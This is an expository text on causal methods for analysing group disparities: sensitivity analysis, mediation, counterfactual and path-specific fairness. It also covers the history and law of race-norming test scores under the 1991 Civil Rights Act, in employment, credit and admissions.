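Sensitivity analysis calculates how much an omitted confounder could change a result. Park, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal decomposition analysis*, derived a general formula for the bias in a disparity reduction. When the relationships are linear, the size of the bias is simply

```
bias  =  α × δ × β
```

Here α is the difference between the groups in the mediator, δ is the difference in the confounder between people one unit apart on the mediator, and β is the effect of the confounder on the outcome. In the original wealth example, the share of people with high scores was 40 percentage points higher in group A, everyone with a high score was wealthy, no one with a low score was, and wealth raised the repayment rate by 40 percentage points. The bias is 0.4 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is the whole gap. If any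 of the three numbers were zero, there would be no bias.

Park and colleagues applied the method to the gap in cardiovascular health between Black women and white men, this time with education as the only mediator. The gap was 0.965 points on a health score, or 0.42 standard deviations. They estimated that it would shrink by 37.3% if Black women had the same education as white men of similar age and family medical history. Without adjustment for childhood poverty and abuse, both measured confounders, the estimate would have been 50.2%.

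Discrimination is an obvious candidate for a remaining confounder, since it may both shorten a person's education and damage their health. Suppose it lowered the health score by about one point. The 37.3% would then fall to zero only if discrimination were 20.8 percentage points more common among people with one level less of education, for instance those with no schooling compared with those who finished junior high school. Park and colleagues consider such a large difference unlikely.

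They also express the strength of a confounder as the share of variance it explains, after accounting for the variables already in the analysis. A confounder that explained 10.7% of the variance in both education and health would reduce the estimate to zero, and one that explained 6.4% would make it statistically insignificant. By a common rule of thumb, 10.7% is a medium-sized effect and 6.4% a small one. The finding therefore looks fairly secure when measured by discrimination rates, but much less so when measured by variance. Judging whether a confounder of that strength exists takes knowledge of the subject, because neither figure can establish it.

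The confounders an analyst has measured give her some idea of how strong an unmeasured one could plausibly be. In the 2020 study, which equalized education and discrimination together, the researchers imagined an unmeasured yes-or-no factor as strongly related to cardiovascular health as age was. To eliminate the estimated reduction, the factor would have to be about 80 percentage points more common in one group than in the other, among people with the same education and experience of discrimination. However, the method used in that study assumed that the factor was unrelated to race, sex and childhood circumstances, which rules out many of the most likely confounders. The 2023 method also allows for confounders that result from group membership.

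The variance-based version works only for continuous outcomes, so a lender's approvals and refusals would require the general formula, which has many more unknowns. Neither accounts for errors in measuring the mediator, such as those in the New York study's inferred credit scores.

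## How redistribution differs from mediation effects and counterfactual fairness

Suppose an analyst has shown that giving group B the credit scores of group A would close 18 points of a 28-point gap in approvals. It is tempting to conclude that 18 points of the effect of belonging to group B run through credit scores, or that the lender would have approved a particular rejected applicant had she belonged to group A. Neither conclusion follows, because they answer different questions:

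| | Question | What changes in the hypothetical world |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | What would happen to the gap if group B's scores followed another distribution? | Scores across group B |
| Mediation | How much of the effect of group status on people's outcomes runs through their scores? | Each person's score, to what it would be with another group status |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would this applicant get the same decision if her group status were different? | One person's group status and everything it affects |

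The last two questions make sense only if we can say what the same person would be like with a different group status. Even when we can, the three questions may have different answers.

### Natural indirect effects

Mediation is easiest to understand when someone can change the cause. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) uses the example of HIV patients in Nigeria who took one of two drug combinations. Patients may take one combination more regularly than the other, and missed doses may make treatment more likely to fail. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the difference in failure rates comes from this difference in adherence.

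Let M(g) be the adherence a patient would have on combination g, and Y(g, m) her outcome on combination g with adherence m. The effect of switching everyone from combination b to combination a then splits into two parts:

```
total effect             =  E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(b, M(b))]
natural indirect effect  =  E[Y(b, M(a))] − E[Y(b, M(b))]
natural direct effect    =  E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(b, M(a))]
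```

The indirect effect is the change in outcomes when every patient stays on combination b but her adherence changes to what it would have been on a. The direct effect is the further change when patients switch from b to a and their adherence stays at that level.

The difficulty is the term Y(b, M(a)). To observe it, a researcher would have to put a patient on combination a to see how regularly she took it, then go back in time and put her on b with the same adherence. A randomized trial shows adherence on a for some patients and outcomes on b for others, but never both for the same patient at the same time. Analysts therefore usually assume that

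```
Y(b, m) ⫫ M(a) | x
```

This means that, among patients with the same background x, adherence on combination a is unrelated to how patients would fare on b at any given level of adherence. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because it links two worlds that cannot both occur. No experiment can test it. It generally fails if the cause affects something that influences both the mediator and the outcome. In the HIV example, one combination may be more toxic, and toxicity may affect both adherence and treatment success.

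The problem is worse when the cause is group membership, because group membership affects many confounders of an adult mediator, such as schooling and health.

Redistribution avoids the cross-world assumption because it draws the new scores from those recorded in group A. The analyst still has to assume no unmeasured confounding of score and outcome within group B, but an experiment could in principle ensure this by assigning scores at random.

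The epidemiologist James Robins discussed random draws in mediation analysis in 2003, and other researchers soon used them to define direct and indirect effects. In the most common version, published by VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins in 2014, the "interventional" indirect effect replaces each person's M(a) with a random draw from the distribution of M(a) among people with the same background. It equals the natural indirect effect if the cross-world assumption and the usual assumptions about confounding hold. In the HIV study, the estimate was a 0.14 percentage point difference in the risk of treatment failure, which was not statistically significant. This number measures how much of the drugs' effect runs through adherence if the cross-world assumption holds, but otherwise it only compares two hypothetical random assignments of adherence levels to patients.

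### An effect through the mediator that nobody has

Miles argues that a measure of mediation should be zero if there is nobody whose mediator responds to the cause and whose outcome responds to that change in the mediator. The natural indirect effect meets this criterion, but the interventional one can fail it. A simplified version of the argument uses pupils who may or may not have a tutor:

| | Share of pupils | Tutor with status B | Tutor with status A | Passes the exam |
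|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town pupils | 50% | No | Yes | Never |
| Country pupils | 50% | No | No | Only with a tutor |

Town pupils would have a tutor if they had status A, but they would fail with or without one. Country pupils would pass with a tutor, but they would not have one under either status. Group status therefore affects no pupil's result through tutoring, so the natural indirect effect is zero.

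With status A, half of all pupils would have a tutor. If a lottery gave every pupil in group B a 50% chance of a tutor, half of the country pupils would get one and pass. Country pupils make up half of the group, so the pass rate would rise from 0 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

An analyst who knew where the pupils lived could avoid this result by drawing separately for town and country, because country pupils with status A have no tutors either. Miles's own counterexamples are harder to resolve. In one, group status affects the variable an analyst would use to separate the two kinds of people, and drawing within levels of that variable can produce a false effect of almost 0.5. The tutoring example also lacks overlap, because nobody in group B has a tutor. Miles's counterexample has overlap and still produces false effects arbitrarily close to 0.25.

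The interventional effect can also have the wrong sign. Suppose that changing status from B to A would give 10% of pupils a tutor they need to pass. Another 50% would lose their tutor but fail either way, and the remaining 40% have a tutor with either status and need one to pass. Through tutoring, the change would raise the pass rate from 40% to 50% without harming anyone, but it would lower the share of pupils with a tutor from 90% to 50%. If a lottery gave group B the lower share, only half of the pupils who need a tutor would have one, and the pass rate would fall to 25%.

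VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated the first problem in 2017, but thought it would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", where the people whose mediator responds to the cause are entirely different from the people whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling out such settings is an additional assumption, and that the sign can be wrong even when that assumption holds. Complete separation between these two groups is probably rare, but partial separation can also distort the estimate. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the two effects agree when the mediator has the same average effect on the outcome among comparable people, whatever their status.

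In the first tutoring example, 0.25 still correctly measures the effect of a possible policy. If an education authority held that lottery, group B's pass rate would rise by 25 points. Miles accepts this use of the number and considers it directly relevant to research on disparities. He adds that his criteria have no meaning if nobody can change the exposure, and some researchers think nobody can change race.

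However, the 0.25 would be a poor explanation of a gap, because every pupil in group A fails too. There was no gap to begin with, and the lottery would put group B 25 points ahead. The lottery is also not the best policy, since giving the same number of tutors to the country pupils would raise the pass rate by 50 points.

Didden distinguishes research on how an exposure produces its effects from research on how changing the mediators would affect a disparity. The second kind may concern either the disparity the exposure causes or the observed disparity. Didden's study of German pay concerns the observed gap, so its estimate that equalizing ten characteristics would reduce the gap by up to 86% does not mean that 86% of the effect of sex on pay is mediated by those characteristics.

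### Changing one person's group status

Counterfactual fairness concerns individual decisions. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have the same distribution had her protected attribute, such as race or sex, been different. For an applicant from group B with records x, the condition is

```
P(D(a) = 1 | x, b)  =  P(D(b) = 1 | x, b)
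```

where D(a) is the decision she would get with status A and D(b) the one she would get with status B. Checking it requires a model of how her records came about. Imagine that status A adds 20 points to anyone's credit score because of how schools and employers treat people:

```
score = 600 + 20 (if group A) + u
```

Here u stands for everything else that affects the score, including family background. Group status does not change u, but for historical reasons it averages 40 points higher in group A. The average scores are 700 in group A and 640 in group B.

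Suppose the lender approves scores of 700 or more, and an applicant from group B has a score of 690. The test has three steps:

1. Infer her u from her records: 690 − 600 = 90.
2. Change her status to A and leave u as it is.
3. Recalculate her score: 600 + 20 + 90 = 710.

The lender would now approve her, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. Lowering the cutoff to 680 for group B would make it fair. That adjustment offsets only 20 points of the 60-point difference in average scores, because the other 40 come from family background, which her status does not cause. Marginal redistribution removes all 60 points, whatever their cause.

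Leaving the protected attribute out of a model does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If people of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than others, the insurer overcharges them. In a linear model, adding race to the regression solves the problem by canceling the part of the preference for red that comes from race.

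A prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Few recorded variables meet this condition for race or sex, so an analyst may have to estimate hidden ones like u. Kusner and colleagues did this with data on 21,790 American law students, predicting their first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left those two out. Two predictors designed to be counterfactually fair had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, or 5% to 6% more than the full model. These two are fair only if the causal models behind them are right, which the experiment did not test.

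Kusner and colleagues reject fairness tests based on average effects, because an average of zero could hide strong discrimination against half the population and equally strong favoritism toward the other half. The same criticism applies to using redistribution to judge individual decisions, because redistribution describes only groups.

### Passing one test and failing another

Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, start from a model that has learned to imitate a biased admissions committee. They propose two corrections. The "equal opportunity" version gives applicants with the same test score the same prediction, whatever their sex. The "affirmative action" version, which is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, also corrects for any advantage that men had in preparing for the test. In a simulation, the predicted chances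 of admission for three applicants were:

| Applicant | Test score | Original model | Equal opportunity | Affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 85 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Man | 85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Woman | 65 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The equal opportunity version doesn't use sex but keeps its effect on test scores, so it passes the first test and fails the second. The affirmative action version does the reverse. Both corrections change the predictions, whereas redistribution would change the women's scores and keep the original model. A gap would remain because that model gives a man and a woman with the same score different chances.

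Path-specific fairness is a more flexible requirement, which forbids a protected attribute to affect decisions along some causal paths but allows it along others. In an example from Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, race affects educational opportunities, which raise test scores in two ways. They make applicants better prepared for college, and they give them access to coaching for the test. An admissions committee might accept the first path and object to the second. It would then require that

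```
E[D_Π(g′) | w]  =  E[D | w]
```

where Π is the set of forbidden paths, w is the information on which the comparison is based, and D_Π(g′) is the decision if race changed to g′ along those paths only. In this example, the test score would change as if the applicant had had different access to coaching, while her preparation stayed the same. If all paths are forbidden and w includes all of the applicant's records, the requirement is the same as counterfactual fairness. Which paths to forbid is a moral or legal judgment.

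The lender's scores show how much the tests can disagree. Assume that scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60, and compare four rules:

| Rule | Approved now (A, B) | Approved after redistribution (A, B) | Counterfactually fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 700 for everyone | 50%, 16% | 50%, 50% | No |
| 700 for A, 680 for B | 50%, 25% | 50%, 63% | Yes |
| 700 for A, 640 for B | 50%, 50% | 50%, 84% | No |
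| Lottery | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | Yes |

The common cutoff has no residual disparity after redistribution, but it fails the other two tests. The second rule is counterfactually fair, although it approves twice as many people in group A as in group B. The third equalizes approval rates by overcompensating individuals. It approves an applicant from group B with a score of 650, who would have scored 670 with status A and fallen below group A's cutoff. If the lender kept either rule with separate cutoffs after redistribution, group B would have the higher approval rate. Only the lottery, which ignores creditworthiness, passes all three tests.

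### Counterfactual fairness and equal rates

A 2023 paper by Rosenblatt and Witter argued that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity, the requirement that all groups have the same distribution of predictions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows that this is not true in general. Silva, who helped propose counterfactual fairness, accepts that it implies parity in the special case where a predictor uses only hidden factors that are independent of group membership. In the lender's case, u is higher on average in group A, so the second rule in the table is fair to individuals but unequal between groups.

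Parity does not imply counterfactual fairness either, even if group status is as good as randomly assigned. Silva's example is a rule that measures how many standard deviations a person's score is from her own group's average. The result has the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Whether the rule is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the score a person has with one status and the score she would have with the other.

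Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above their own group's average, and an applicant scores one standard deviation above hers. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's scores under the two group statuses. If ρ is 1, she would be just as far above average with the other status, and the lender would still approve her. If ρ is 0.5, she would on average be only half a standard deviation above, and her chance of approval would be about 72%. No data can reveal ρ, because nobody has a score under both statuses. An analyst who uses a rank-preserving map to work out what would happen to an individual with the other status in effect assumes that ρ is 1.

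Redistribution does not depend on ρ. It uses the distribution of scores in each group, which can be observed in the data, and does not require knowing how the scores one person would have with different statuses are related.

### The cost of causal fairness constraints

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that decision rules which satisfy causal definitions of fairness are almost always worse than some alternative for a whole class of stakeholders. Their theorem concerns an institution that can approve only a limited share of applicants, such as a college. It has three main conditions:

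- The stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about the value of diversity. In the main example, they all want more graduates and attach a value of zero or more to admitting someone from an underrepresented group.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so that no large number of applicants are exactly tied. For path-specific fairness, this must also hold jointly for the values the same applicant would have with different group statuses.
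- For path-specific fairness, the information w takes a finite number of values, at least two of which occur in every group.

For almost every population that meets these conditions, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning there is another policy within the admissions limit that every one of these stakeholders prefers. The result also covers two fairness definitions based on what would happen to applicants after admission. One requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but the probability of picking one at random is zero.

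The reason is that an efficient policy sets a cutoff for each group and admits the applicants above it. A fairness definition requires several equalities between the groups, and a single pair of cutoffs can satisfy them all only by coincidence. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, for each of the causally fair policies, another available policy produced both more graduates and more diversity.

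A second theorem shows that counterfactual fairness can force a college to admit people by lottery. Suppose the college knows only race and test score, and that anyone might have had any score if her race had been different. Under a fair policy, the chance of admission for the applicant most likely to get in must equal the average chance of all the people she might have been with another race. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that same chance. The fairness condition then gives everyone in her own group the same chance too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

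Neither theorem applies to the lender with cutoffs of 700 and 680, because status A adds exactly 20 points to everybody's score. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception but expect such constant shifts to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores differently.

The phrase "every stakeholder" also leaves out anyone who values a fair procedure for its own sake and would accept fewer graduates to have one. The theorem shows that causal fairness means giving up some graduates and diversity, but it cannot show that this loss is too large.

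The theorem does not apply to redistribution as a calculation, because redistribution changes the scores and does not constrain the decision rule. A policy based on the calculation would constrain decisions, but less tightly. A college required to admit a certain share of group B could still choose the best-prepared applicants within each group, and such a policy can be efficient. If the college instead tried to reach that share by adding points to applicants' scores at random, it would admit some weaker applicants ahead of stronger ones from the same group. All of these stakeholders would prefer to admit the same number from each group on merit.

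### Bounds when the data cannot settle the question

The data may still limit the possible answers about individuals. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high score, and 70% of group A and 40% of group B have one. Suppose also that group status is as good as random, so 70% of group B would have had high scores with status A. What chance of approval would a rejected applicant from group B have had with status A?

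If everyone in group B who has a high score would have kept it, another 30% of the group would have gained one. That is half of the 60% whom the lender rejected, so the chance is 50%. At the other extreme, all the rejected applicants would have had high scores and most of those who now have high scores would have lost them, so the chance is 100%. A larger sample would not narrow this range, but redistribution gives an approval rate of 70% in either case.

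Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, developed a way to calculate such ranges for more complicated problems. Their algorithm first searches for causal diagrams compatible with the data, and the analyst discards any that conflict with what is known about the subject. For each remaining diagram, the algorithm generates many versions of the hidden factors and causal mechanisms that fit the data, and calculates the fairness measure for each. It then reports an interval, such as the middle 95% of the results. The method requires categorical data but does not assume that relationships are linear.

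Rho and colleagues applied it to COMPAS risk scores, dividing differences between groups into direct, indirect and "spurious" effects. Spurious effects come from common causes of the protected attribute and the score, such as birthplace, which may be related to race because of segregation. The researchers found a positive spurious effect for African-American defendants compared with all others, meaning that such background factors were associated with higher risk scores. They also found a negative direct effect of age, with older defendants getting lower scores.

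The race result concerns disparity associated with birthplace, which counterfactual fairness leaves out because changing a defendant's race would not change where she was born. Redistributing a mediator such as prior convictions could still reduce this disparity if birthplace affects risk scores partly through those convictions.

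## Adjusting recorded scores by group and what the law allows

From 1981 to 1991, public employment offices in the United States redistributed job applicants' test scores. They ranked each applicant within her own racial or ethnic group, then merged the groups' percentiles into one list. This amounts to applying a rank-preserving map to recorded scores. It changed who was referred to employers without changing anyone's abilities. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

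### How employment offices converted the scores

The test was the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which covers verbal, numerical, perceptual and manual abilities. State offices had long used versions of it for about 450 occupations, according to a 1991 policy notice reprinted in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999). In the early 1980s the department's Employment Service concluded that one test could predict performance in virtually all of the 12,000 jobs in its occupational dictionary. The service began encouraging states to refer applicants to employers in order of score, highest first.

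Black test takers averaged about one standard deviation below white ones, and Hispanic test takers about half a standard deviation below, so ranking by raw scores would have left few of them near the top. The Employment Service therefore converted the scores, in three steps:

1. Combine the applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs.
2. Convert each score to a percentile within a reference sample of Black, Hispanic or "other" workers, depending on the applicant's group.
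3. Rank all applicants by percentile, and send the percentiles to employers without naming the group.

Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist and critic of race-norming, reports in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) that for many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became a percentile of 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else.

By 1989, 40 states had introduced the system in at least one office, according to *The VG-GATB Program*, a chapter of a National Academy of Sciences committee's report on the test. In late 1991, the Labor Department counted about 30 states using the system and said no office relied on it for most of its referrals. About 600,000 people took the test each year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

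Few applicants knew about the conversion. One applicant in Virginia received a handout explaining that a score of 50 meant he had beaten 49% of test takers nationwide, according to Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a magazine article hostile to the practice. The National Academy committee supported adjusting scores but called it deceptive to hide the separate reference groups from applicants.

The committee also found a technical fault in the Employment Service's method, which calculated the gap between groups by pooling workers from many jobs. In an example from the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, minority applicants score an average of 6 points lower than majority applicants for each of two jobs, but 7 points lower when the jobs are pooled, because they are more likely to apply for the job with lower-scoring applicants. The committee recommended using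 the average gap among applicants for the same job. In the language of redistribution, this is a conditional adjustment with the job applied for as an allowable covariate.

### The same conversion in two situations

Suppose test scores are normally distributed, with an average of 50 in group A and 40 in group B and a standard deviation of 10 in both. An employer accepts everyone who scores 55 or more. The cutoff is half a standard deviation above group A's average and one and a half above group B's, so 30.9% of group A and 6.7% of group B pass.

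Giving each member of group B the score at the same percentile of group A adds 10 points to everyone in group B. Both pass rates are then 30.9%. Whether the employer has corrected an error depends on what the original scores meant:

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 30.9% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Average skill of those accepted, if the test understates group B's skill by 10 points | 61.4 | 69.4 | 61.4 |
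| Average skill of those accepted, if the test is accurate | 61.4 | 59.4 | 51.4 |

If the test understates group B's skill by 10 points, the employer was requiring a skill of 65 from group B and 55 from group A. Converting the scores removes this double standard, and the people accepted from the two groups are equally skilled.

If the test is accurate, conversion lowers the standard for group B to 45. The newly accepted people have an average skill of 49.2, about 12 points below the average for those accepted from group A. Conversion closes the gap in acceptances without changing anyone's skill, so a gap in performance will appear among the people hired.

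The example also assumes that the employer can accept everyone who passes. An employment office that refers a fixed number of people has to turn away one person for each person the conversion adds. If the groups are equally large and the number of places stays the same, the cutoff after conversion rises to 58.9, and group A's acceptance rate falls from 30.9% to 18.8%.

### Evidence that a test is biased

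A gap in average scores can arise in either situation. To tell them apart, an analyst can compare the later performance of people from different groups who had the same score. Members of group B will do better than members of group A with equal scores if the test understates group B's skill, and equally well if the test is accurate.

The committee made this comparison in the National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, using 72 studies of particular jobs. Each study had at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers, and most measured performance by supervisors' ratings. In most of the studies, supervisors rated Black workers lower than nonminority workers with the same test score, with a median difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the test had understated Black workers' skill by a full standard deviation, their ratings would have been expected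 to be about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those of nonminority workers with the same score, given the weak correlation between scores and ratings in these studies.

The supervisors' ratings may also have been biased. In a review of 74 studies that the committee cites, white raters placed the average white worker above 64% of Black workers, while Black raters placed the average Black worker above 67% of white workers. Biased ratings could therefore match the scores from a biased test. But a second review, of studies that had both ratings and objective measures such as units produced or accidents, found racial differences of about the same size overall in the two. For direct measures of output, the difference was somewhat larger in the ratings (a correlation with race of 0.22, against 0.16 for output), so some bias is plausible. That bias would have to be large to hide a test error of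 a whole standard deviation.

The comparison covers only people who were hired, and lenders have a similar gap in their data. A bank can check whether borrowers from two groups with equal credit scores repay equally often, but it has no repayment record for applicants it refused. A low score caused by a thin credit history may therefore be wrong without the bank being able to tell from its own files.

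### An unbiased test that shuts out able workers

The committee thought the GATB was not biased against Black applicants in this sense, but it still recommended adjusting their scores because the test predicted performance weakly. Across 755 studies, the committee estimated an average correlation of 0.3 between scores and performance. A test this weak rejects many people who would have done the job well, and more of them come from the group with lower scores.

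Its example was a study of 136 carpenters already in work, divided by somewhat arbitrary cutoffs into good and poor workers and into those who would have passed or failed the test:

| | White, failed | White, passed | Black, failed | Black, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor workers | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

Among good workers, 15% of the white carpenters and half of the Black ones failed the test, so by that measure it was unfair to Black carpenters. But among those who passed, 13% of the white carpenters and 38% of the Black ones were poor workers, so a pass overstated how well a Black carpenter was likely to perform. When a test is imperfect and groups differ in average score, a selector generally cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness.

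The committee proposed an adjustment that would give people of equal performance the same average score, whatever their group. Measure scores and performance in standard deviations, with group A's averages at zero. Let *m* be the gap in average scores, *r* the correlation between score and performance, and *p* a person's performance. If a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, group B's average performance is *rm* below group A's, and

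```
average score at performance p, group A  =  r·p
average score at performance p, group B  =  −m + r·(p + r·m)

=  r·p − (1 − r²)·m
```

Adding (1 − r²)m to each score in group B closes the difference. When *r* is 0.3, this adjustment is 91% of the gap. In the example with a cutoff of 55, that is 9.1 points, which raises group B's acceptance rate to 27.8%. A perfect test would need no adjustment, whereas full within-group conversion closes the whole gap however good the test is.

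When offices refer 20% of majority applicants, they refer about 4% of minority applicants if they rank by raw score and 20% if they use within-group conversion. The committee judged the loss to employers from conversion to be small. In its main scenario, conversion lowers the correlation between score and performance from 0.22 to 0.20, so an employer loses roughly a tenth of what it gains from testing. The loss is about a fifth if the test overpredicts Black workers' performance, as the 72 studies suggest, and it matters more when an employer can choose from 10 or 20 candidates for each job.

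In the National Academies' *Central Recommendations*, the committee therefore advised keeping the adjustments but telling employers and applicants about them. They would see the applicant's percentile within a named group and the applicant's chance of being a better-than-average worker. For a Black applicant in the middle of her group, that chance was 40%, compared with 50% for one in the middle of the "other" group. The committee also suggested studying a compromise in which offices would refer everyone who qualified on either the raw or the converted list. No white applicant would lose a referral, but each would face more competition at the interview.

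Gottfredson argues that the committee presented a political choice as a scientific finding. Any unbiased but imperfect test fails the committee's standard when groups differ in average score, so meeting the standard requires building a bias into the test. She also objects to treating all "good" workers as equally able. In her simulation for carpenters, the adjustment raises the number of good Black workers who pass from 8 to 14 of 16, but it also raises the number of poor ones who pass from 5 to 17 of 29, so more than half of the Black carpenters who pass are poor workers.

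The formula above confirms her logical point. The committee's statistics show who bears the burden of a weak test, but they cannot establish that employers ought to shift that burden. She also complains that the committee underestimated the test's validity, but this affects the case for adjustment less than it may seem. If the true correlation were 0.5, the committee's formula would still close 75% of the gap. However, employers would lose more from adjustment if the test were better.

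### What happens after an adjusted score wins a loan

A mistaken job referral may cost an applicant little more than an interview, but a loan she cannot repay leaves her worse off. Suppose repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. If *p* is her chance of repaying, the expected change is

```
50·p − 100·(1 − p)  =  150·p − 100
```

The loan improves her score on average only if *p* is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the lender earns $1 on each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default, so it breaks even at 80%. Approving people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying costs the lender money but tends to raise their scores. Approving people below 67% tends to lower their scores and cost the lender money.

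The lender described earlier entered high scores for half of group B's low scorers, picked at random. Only 60% of them would repay, so their scores would later fall by an average of 10 points. If 90% of them would have repaid despite their low scores, the same change to the records would have led their scores to rise by an average of 35 points.

Lydia Liu and colleagues showed in a 2018 paper, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, that requiring equal approval rates can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how far the lender has to relax its standard. When scores understate a group's ability to repay, the requirement helps in a wider range of cases. Their results come from a model of one round of lending, not from following borrowers whose scores were adjusted. A credit score is also an incomplete measure of welfare, since a borrower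 who defaults may lose her house.

### The 1991 ban

The Justice Department challenged the GATB conversions in 1986. Its civil rights chief, William Bradford Reynolds, held that racial classifications were unconstitutional whether they were meant to help or to harm. According to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, supporters of preferential treatment replied that equal rules alone could not undo disadvantages the law had helped create. The Employment Service agreed to stop expanding the system until the National Academy had reviewed it.

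The review, published in 1989, supported adjustment, but Congress later banned it. According to Gottfredson, the committee's idea of fairness had entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. The sponsors of the 1991 bill, anxious to show that it would not impose quotas, then accepted the ban.

Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 (U.S. Code, 2011) bars employers and employment agencies from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin when they select or refer people for jobs or promotions. They also may not "otherwise alter" the results on those grounds. The Labor Department ended the conversions in December 1991 but let states keep using the test.

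The ban covers both situations in the worked example. It has no exception for a test that understates one group's skill, so an employer who proved a 10-point error could not add the 10 points back for that group. The employer would have to repair or replace the test for everyone.

The same act, *Public Law 102-166* (1991), also strengthened the rule that had made adjustment attractive. Since the U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an employer's neutral test could be unlawful because of its effects, which lawyers call disparate impact. The act confirmed that workers could sue on this ground. If a test has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to a lawyer's 2007 testimony to the EEOC, the federal agency for employment discrimination. A common warning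 sign is a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's. In the worked example, group B's rate is 22% of group A's.

An employer in this position cannot adjust the scores and may not be allowed to discard them either. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven had discarded the results of firefighters' promotion exams because of their racial impact. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was itself discrimination (Littler Mendelson, 2009).

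### Automated hiring tools

The ban plainly covers a hiring tool that converts candidates' assessment scores to percentiles within each race, as the GATB procedure did. Using a preprocessor to alter one group's inputs before they reach a model offers little protection, because this also changes the results on the basis of group membership, and the ban's phrase "otherwise alter" is broad.

The provision does not define "test", so a vendor might argue that a model that ranks résumés is not one. Even if the argument succeeded, the employer would still face the general prohibition on treating applicants differently by race or sex, including the rule in the next paragraph of the statute against letting either be a motivating factor in an employment decision.

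Developers have more legal freedom before they score anyone. They can use group data to find a faulty question, compare several models, or calculate how redistribution would change a gap, as long as the finished tool applies one formula to every applicant. No candidate's score then depends on her race, though a court could still object to a design chosen for its racial results.

An older attempt of this kind narrowed the gap in scores only modestly. To settle a lawsuit by the Golden Rule Insurance Company, Illinois agreed to build its licensing exams for insurance agents from questions on which the results of Black and white test takers differed little. These differences tend to be smallest on very easy and very hard questions, which provide little information about most candidates, and the settlement also discouraged the hard ones. The National Academy committee concluded that the method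 would weaken the test while removing much less of the gap than adjusting scores would.

Another race-neutral option is to set a minimum score and choose at random among those who reach it. In the committee's main scenario, this cut the correlation between score and performance from 0.22 to 0.13 or less, depending on the minimum, and referral rates still differed between groups.

### Enforcement, credit, admissions and Europe

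In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. An order cannot repeal a statute, so workers could still sue under the 1991 act. Federal selection guidelines in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still treated an unjustified adverse impact as discriminatory in June 2026. The order reduced federal pressure on employers to close gaps, but it did not loosen the ban on adjusting scores, which is the main legal obstacle to closing them that way.

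The 1991 ban covers only employment. In credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination against applicants, and its regulations have long barred lenders from using race in a system for judging creditworthiness, so a lender would not be allowed to add points for one race. The law does provide for special-purpose credit programs, which serve groups with particular needs under a written plan. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed restricting these programs and removing disparate impact from the act's regulations. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court read in 2015 as allowing disparate-impact claims.

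In university admissions, the main constraint is the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It ended the use of race as a factor in its own right at nearly all American colleges, and adjusting test scores by race would be an especially direct use of it. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if they tie it to her own character or abilities.

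The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems for recruitment, consumer credit scoring and admission to education as high-risk. Their developers must check training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

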